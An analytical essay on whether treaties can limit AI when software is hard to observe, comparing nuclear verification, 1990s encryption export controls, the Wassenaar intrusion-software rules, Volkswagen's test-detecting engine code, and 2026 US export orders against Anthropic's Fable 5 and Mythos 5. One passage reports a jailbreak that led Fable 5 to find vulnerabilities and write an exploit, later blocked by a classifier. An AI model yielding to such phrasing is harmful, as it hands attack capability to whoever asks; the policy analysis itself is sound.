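# Can Software Be Regulated? AI, Invisibility and Treaties That Depend on Observation

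## The claim that software cannot be controlled

Proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would have states, above all the United States and China, accept limits on how they develop or use the most capable AI systems. A common objection is that no such treaty could work because AI is software. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an AI system is a file that a government can copy to a thousand machines overnight, or turn to a new purpose by giving it a different instruction, and a foreign observer would see no change. If nobody can see violations, a state that complies has no protection against one that doesn't, so a prudent government will not sign.

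Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, raised the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 28 February 2019, when the journalist Thomas Friedman asked him whether his experience with nuclear weapons suggested a similar need to regulate AI. According to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), in the campus newspaper The Tech, Kissinger described arms control as a "theory of numbers" that aimed to reduce how many weapons each country had. He said the transparency this required would be "very hard to establish" in AI, and so "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

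That last remark adds to the worry about hidden files, because if a rival's ignorance is itself a weapon, states have a reason to hide their AI even when they could show it. By contrast, a state gains from letting its rivals know about its nuclear missiles, since missiles they don't know about can't deter them. At a separate conference in Washington, covered in Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness*, Kissinger said that a state cannot simply put a secret AI capability "on the table" as a threat, as it can with conventional or nuclear arms, and that the whole concept of arms control would need rethinking.

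In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) contrasted nuclear weapons, which are physical and therefore countable, with AI, whose essence they considered "conceptual" and whose deployment they thought difficult to observe. They still urged the American and Chinese presidents to meet and discuss AI arms control, and looked ahead to an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. They also listed "mass computing capacity", which is much less conceptual than the rest of their account of AI, among the things that made the United States and China the only two AI superpowers.

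Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the claim much more bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026. They write that visibility is hard to achieve under the best of circumstances and "impossible to meet with AI". Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US security think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They give the example of a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords) at noon and helps to design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

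Dodge and Hochberg extend the point to everything that states compete over in AI. They list time on AI chips, trained models, engineering talent and electricity generation, and claim that none of these can be inspected or capped. The example does not support so broad a claim. It shows that a change in a model's use is invisible, which is a serious difficulty for any treaty about use, but it has no bearing on whether an outsider can see a power station.

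According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part containing these passages. One of the authors had developed its ideas and structure in conversation with Claude, and the authors edited the result. They published it under their own names and are responsible for the argument, but the wording is weaker evidence of the two specialists' independent judgment than a reader might assume.

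Stripped of its examples, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is software.
2. Anyone who holds a piece of software can copy it at almost no cost, and it looks like nothing from outside.
3. A treaty works only if each party can observe whether the others are keeping it.
4. Therefore a treaty that limits AI cannot work.

The conclusion follows only if AI is nothing more than software, or if observers can learn nothing useful from the parts that are not software. Much of the dispute is about whether either condition holds.

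### What a model is made of

Qwen3-8B is a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It is small by current standards. Anyone can download it, and its dimensions are public.

The model's source code consists of programmer-readable instructions that tell a computer how to assemble and run the model. The code alone does very little because the model's abilities lie in its weights, about 8 billion numbers that no programmer chose and nobody can read as instructions. At two bytes each, the weights take up roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

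Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses this term only for models whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into short units called tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets users send questions to the model.

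Training produces the weights. A computer starts with random weights, uses them to predict the next token in a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, with the weights fixed. Both take place on the same kinds of machine. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training recently took up nearly 70 per cent of the capacity of AI data centres, but expects the balance to move towards inference over the next five to ten years.

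Both also consume compute, meaning computing power. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, uses the standard approximation for training:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For Qwen3-8B, the total is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

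An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's widely used H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, and a training run might sustain 40 per cent of that. At that rate, training Qwen3-8B would take 1,000 chips about fifty days, or a single chip well over a century. This is only a rough estimate, as Alibaba's actual chips and schedule may have been quite different. Developers therefore gather chips by the thousand in data centres. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a training cluster as "a physical industrial installation" that draws power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain for its chips.

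| Part | In the case of Qwen3-8B | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A modest set of programs | Information |
| Training data | 36 trillion tokens of text | Information |
| Weights | 8 billion numbers, about 16 gigabytes | Information |
| AI chips | About 1,000 for fifty days, if H100s | Physical |
| Data centre | Building, power supply, cooling, network | Physical |

Training and inference do not fit neatly into either kind, because they are work that physical machines do on information. The machines use electricity and give off heat, but the content of the calculation is not physical, so a sceptic and a defender of AI treaties can both cite the same training run in support of their view.

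Arms control distinguishes monitoring from verification. The Institute for National Strategic Studies describes monitoring as observing, collecting and recording information that bears on whether a state is complying with an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying, a judgement that draws on the information from monitoring. For example, a government that photographs a data centre by satellite is monitoring it. To verify compliance, the government also needs to know what the treaty permits and decide whether the data centre breaks it.

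### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that software cannot be controlled may mean that a government cannot regulate it at home, that nobody can stop it from spreading, or that no state can check whether a rival is keeping a promise about it. Even for a single model, one of these claims can be true and another false. Beijing can give Alibaba orders about its next model, but nobody can take Qwen3-8B back from the people who have already downloaded it. Neither fact determines whether Washington could have detected the training run from abroad.

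In domestic debates, people who claim that software cannot be controlled usually argue that it is mathematics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that a brain also does sums when its neurons fire and that the whole universe can be described as maths. Amodei's answer rebuts the idea that being mathematical puts something beyond the law, but it leaves open whether a particular law would work. Andreessen's list also includes chips, which are manufactured goods. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, from his investment firm a16z, makes a similar distinction. It says that attempts to "regulate math" have failed every time, but that export restrictions on chips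 have had limited and probably positive results.

Howard (2024) made a more exact version of the domestic claim in *Politicians can't change math*, which objected to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor later vetoed. On his account, the bill required developers to give assurance, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone changed up to a quarter of its weights. He argued that no developer can honestly promise this about a released model, because anyone who has the weights can alter them. This is a strong objection to making developers guarantee what strangers will do later, but a much weaker one to making them report a large training run or test a model before release.

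Governments have written rules that attach duties to the making of a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Training Qwen3-8B took about a sixth of the European figure. It is harder to say whether these rules reduce any danger.

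The claim about spread is strongest for open-weight models like Qwen3-8B. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody can recall or patch such a model after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents open release more favorably, because countries that lack the chips to train a model can download one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. They can also strip out its safeguards. Nuclear weapons offer little guidance here. Two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* say that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability.

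But copying a model is different from making one. Someone who downloads Qwen3-8B gets the product of some 50,000 chip-days of work for the price of an internet connection and can modify it, but they would still need chips to produce a much more capable model from scratch. Dodge and Hochberg rely on this difference. They dismiss a treaty but recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, and they cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years. This policy makes sense only if a government can slow the spread of the ability to make advanced AI, so they can object to agreements between rivals but cannot hold that AI is uncontrollable in general.

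That leaves the claim about compliance, which is the one a treaty depends on. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn that AI thinkers often conflate two kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA checks that the nuclear programmes inside a state are civilian, and arms control verification, in which states judge each other's conduct against agreed limits. A company may let its own government inspect it but refuse a foreign one. A rival's conduct also affects what a government will do at home. When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

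Sceptics differ over what cannot be observed. Dodge and Hochberg, who also contend that China would cheat, say it is the use of a model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, focus on its behaviour. They argue that past treaties relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that the weights and code give no outward sign of whether a model will escalate a conflict, and that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". But the article suggests starting with compute, because computing resources leave a footprint that outsiders can measure.

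Defenders of a treaty start from that footprint, proposing to limit the development of powerful models and monitor the hardware it requires. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports researcher Mauricio Baker's view that verification could become manageable if it focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases a draft treaty on monitoring AI chips. It describes research on verification as "nascent" and says that until better tools exist, inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously or the chips would have to be switched off. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, maintaining in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on the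 development and deployment of frontier AI.

In response to the proposal to watch hardware, Dodge and Hochberg agree that hardware is the most visible chokepoint but argue that enforcement has gaps even there. They note that restricted chips reach China through intermediaries, and that Chinese customers rent access to others through cloud services. This shifts the argument from whether software is invisible to how many chips a state could hide or rent, and how much it could do with them.

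## How governments have controlled software, and where they failed

To control software, a government can give orders to the company that writes a program, to the shop, website or cloud service that distributes it, or to the people who use it. It can forbid anyone to pass on a copy. It can also limit what the machine running the program may do, without regulating the program itself. Governments have tried all five approaches, and the results have differed so much that "software" seems too broad a category for any general claim about control.

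People have long believed that all of these would fail. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the world's governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more careful case the same year in *Law and Borders*. They argued that territorial law works because a state has power over the people inside its borders, conduct there mostly affects those people, they have some say in the rules, and anyone who crosses a border knows that the rules have changed. They thought none of this held for a message on the internet, and that a state regulating such messages would end up regulating foreigners too. They therefore wanted the law to treat cyberspace as a separate place with its own rules.

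Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, also lawyers, answered them a decade later in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that a state rarely needs to reach the person at the far end of a connection, because the traffic passes through intermediaries with staff and bank accounts inside its borders, such as internet providers, search engines and payment companies. Pressure on these companies works if it makes the forbidden thing troublesome enough that most people give up.

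One of Goldsmith and Wu's main examples is a French court's order in 2000 that Yahoo keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo objected that it could not tell where its users were. Court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked users to declare their nationality. Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the ruling was the reason. The episode supports Goldsmith and Wu's claim that a state can enforce its law online. American users also lost access to the same auctions, which is the kind of effect Johnson and Post feared.

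### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed it as a munition and required exporters to get a licence from the State Department. Licensing was workable while encryption came in machines that governments and banks bought from a few suppliers.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and even a conviction would not have brought back the copies already in circulation.

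The government also struggled to say what counted as a copy. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but that a floppy disk holding the same programs was a munition. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this distinction to export the source code of a new version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into working software.

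Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code, but the State Department had told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal district court held in 1996 that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it before publication.

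In November 1996, while the case was going on, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which handles civilian goods with military uses. The new rules still restricted exports. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. Bernstein challenged these rules too, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him by two to one. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The appeal ruling never became binding precedent, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having settled that code is speech. In April 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the constitution protects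 source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The controls still had a large effect on ordinary products. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a weaker one, with 40 secret bits, for export. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to download. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one by trial and error in eight days, using computers at his own and neighbouring institutions. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, far too many to search this way. In 2015 security researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

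So the government failed to stop copying, but it controlled distributors for most of a decade. Netscape complied because it was an identifiable company with shareholders to answer to. By the end of the 1990s the controls had become hard to justify. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere and American companies lost sales. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products of any key length to most destinations after a single technical review. People who published source code openly only had to notify the government.

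The policy harmed ordinary users by delaying the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products, but it did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. Encryption was hard to control because a competent programmer could write a good program alone, and the program ran on any computer once it was published. Whether AI would be as hard to control depends on whether it meets the same two conditions. A language model meets the second once its weights are public, but a programmer can't build a good one alone.

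### Intrusion software

The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of arms and sensitive civilian goods, then license exports under their own laws. In December 2013 the group, which then had 41 members, added tools for breaking into computers and phones to its lists. Journalists and human-rights groups had shown that European companies such as Hacking Team in Italy were selling these tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

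The drafters tried to avoid the mistake of controlling every copy. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades a device's protections to extract data or change how its programs run. The list covers the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It omits the intrusion software itself, because otherwise a traveller who took an infected laptop abroad would be exporting a controlled item.

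That last item alarmed security researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that it is real, and sends the details to the program's maker, who may be in another country. This looks much like developing an attack. When the Commerce Department proposed a broad American version of the rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal uncertainty. The Commerce Department gave up its draft, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until March 2022.

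The controls had some effect. In 2016 the Italian government revoked Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company needed separate permission for each customer outside the European Union. Italy could do this because Hacking Team was a known firm with a product and a sales staff. But the arrangement has no inspectors, and its members don't have to block a sale that another member has refused. Companies in countries with looser licensing could keep selling, so the overall effect on the trade was probably modest.

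### Volkswagen's engine software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with hidden engine software that could recognise an official emissions test. Regulators had approved the cars without knowing about it. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

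Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without reading the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel emissions in normal driving, and they put portable instruments in three cars. They drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The American limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, depending on the route. Both had passed laboratory tests on rollers in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit even on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

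The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to adjust them, but California's regulators tested the cars again and found emissions still too high. They and the Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted using the "defeat device". It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

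The Volkswagen case is good evidence that hidden code can be discovered if it has a physical effect that somebody can measure. But the deception took about six years to come out, and the investigators had advantages that don't automatically carry over to AI. The law set an emissions limit in grams, the cars were on public sale, and the engineers could test them in conditions that Volkswagen did not choose. Investigators cannot rent a foreign government's unreleased AI model and test it in the same way.

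### Slot machines and aircraft

Most control of software attracts no attention. Before a casino in Nevada can install a slot machine, the state's gambling regulators have to approve its program, which must be designed to return an average of at least 75 per cent of the money wagered. Inspectors can later check whether the program on the casino floor is the approved one without having to understand it again. They compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one instruction, and compare it with the hash on file.

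The system failed in the early 1990s, when Ronald Harris, a technician who tested gambling machines for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used the board's checking equipment to plant code that made a machine pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain pattern. He could do this because casinos had to let him open their machines. The authorities caught him in 1995, after an accomplice won a suspicious keno jackpot in Atlantic City.

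Aircraft regulators look at how engineers made the program as well as the finished product. Under the standard DO-178C, developers grade each piece of software by what would happen if it failed. Software whose failure could bring down an airliner must meet 71 objectives, including tests that exercise the logic of every decision in the code. This system depends on what the manufacturer tells the regulator. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control program on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

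### AI models as exports

The Biden administration tried to control AI models as files. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of AI chips and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of certain models. This requirement covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights had already been published. The rule also allowed companies based in the United States and close allies to send weights to most destinations. The drafters seem to have learned from PGP, because they tried to restrict only files that were still secret.

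The rule was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which for companies had the same effect as rescinding it.

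Thirteen months later the same administration used export law to restrict two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Both had the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive computer security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

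Yahoo had made a similar complaint in France, but Anthropic's problem was harder because an internet address gives a rough idea of where a person is but does not reveal their citizenship.

The letter, signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required an individual licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a copy described in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It allows the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

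The letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with goods that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review calls the second an odd choice, because the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models would have. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry some factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

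It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights probably receives the technology, whereas a customer receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

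The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow export of the model itself. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving the machine-readable version of a program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though people can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Another argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that a model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not any particular answers.

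The two sides also disagreed about the danger. A report by Amazon researchers had described a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The researchers who objected to the Wassenaar rules had faced the same difficulty, because finding a flaw looks the same whether the aim is to fix it or exploit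 it.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested eight other models and that all of them could reproduce the exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which a letter to Anthropic does not restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed one product while the ability that had worried the government remained available in others.

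The dispute ended in negotiation. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

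No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers, but dropped the case after the order was lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government had also changed course in *Bernstein* before the judges could finish. Similarly, in 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but paid someone else to break in before the court hearing, which left open whether it could have compelled Apple (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). American governments have repeatedly got some or all of what they wanted from software companies without establishing that they had the right to it.

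The Fable order was, though, a very effective demonstration of power over a distributor. Within hours, a letter to one company stopped a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government could not have stopped PGP this way. Copying was hardly a problem with Fable 5, because it was a closed model and every user depended on Anthropic for each answer. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies instead in applying rules about discrete transfers to a service that runs all the time.

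For GPT-5.6, the next model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the administration made a request instead of issuing a legal order. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began the release on 26 June with about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo quoted in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

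OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI then announced a public release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying no such permission was "required or granted".

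The text of the law supported the official. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The scheme was still unfinished when OpenAI agreed to the limits. On the public record, then, the government used no legal power over GPT-5.6.

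Hashim nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, and he has a point. OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, or a new administration can stop asking.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's rules are in a statute, the AI Act, and apply mainly to the maker. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is a total of 10²⁵ operations over the whole of training, so even a slow cluster will cross it if it runs for long enough. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 10,000 chips would reach it in about a month. Bernabei and colleagues incorrectly describe the threshold as a rate per second.

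A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model crosses the computation threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The developer of a designated model has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, with two more years for models that were already on the market. They apply to any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever it has its offices. The law applies Goldsmith and Wu's argument, since American developers want European customers and the Union can deny them access to its market.

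Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The powers are two months old, so there is little record of how they work in practice.

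The Act relies on developers to count their own operations and report the total, much as Boeing reported on its own flight software, so it does not show that the Commission could discover a training run by itself. A developer that files a false report risks being caught, because employees talk and the Commission can ask for records. But a government laboratory would not have to report at all, because the Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty between rivals would probably be most concerned with those systems.

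### The three claims again

A government can regulate software at home. Nevada and the Federal Aviation Administration do so routinely, and the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's software in one evening. Bernabei and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on rules about computing power is political, not technological, and the American record fits that. The Trump administration dropped the weights rule because it disliked the rule, before anyone could find out whether it worked. These cases don't show that such control is wise, or that the Fable order was lawful.

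PGP is strong evidence for the sceptics' claim that nobody can stop software from spreading, but only for programs that somebody has already published. An AI developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can still cut off every user, and a government can make it do so. That control lasts only while the weights stay secret, so a theft or a change of policy could end it permanently.

None of these cases disproves the claim that matters most for a treaty, which is that no state can check whether a rival is keeping a promise about software. In the cases where an authority controlled software successfully, it could enter the building, demand the records or block the sale, and a court could enforce its decisions. Wassenaar is the only agreement between states among these cases, and it leaves each member to police its own exporters. The Volkswagen case comes closest to what a treaty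 would need, because outsiders caught a deliberate deception without the company's help and without reading its code, by measuring a physical effect that the software could not avoid producing.

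## What arms treaties watch, and how

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen measured its cars' exhaust because they had no access to the code. Arms treaties mostly work similarly. Governments worry about how many nuclear warheads a rival could land on their cities. Nobody can observe that in advance, so they limit a proxy, something observable that an attack would depend on. The American and Soviet treaties of the 1970s limited silos and submarines. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

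A proxy can fail because a state hides it, or because the state gains the capability that others fear without changing the proxy. Both have happened under treaties that governments still thought worth having.

### Satellites

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The two governments agreed to limit launchers instead of missiles. Most launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were silos, deep concrete shafts that took months to build and could be photographed by satellite during construction. Spare missiles in storage were much harder to find, but they were also much less useful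 without silos to launch them from.

*Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972, text kept by the Federation of American Scientists) barred both countries from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each side would check the other with its "national technical means", a deliberately vague name for satellites, radar and other sensors that a state operates by itself. No American president publicly admitted to having spy satellites until 1978.

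To make this workable, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them. Putting a roof over a new row of silos was itself a violation, whatever was underneath. The ban exempted existing construction practices, so shipyards that already built submarines under cover could continue.

The agreement was weakest on what satellites were least able to detect. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based ICBM launchers, but dropped the proposal to get a deal and declared only that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The agreement also did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to fit a missile with several that could each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled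 during the 1970s, while the number of launchers hardly changed.

### Counting warheads that nobody can see

Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show whether each missile carries one warhead or ten, because the warheads sit under the nose cone. During flight tests, however, radar can follow a missile as it releases its reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore based the rules of SALT II, signed in 1979, on what each type of missile had done in tests.

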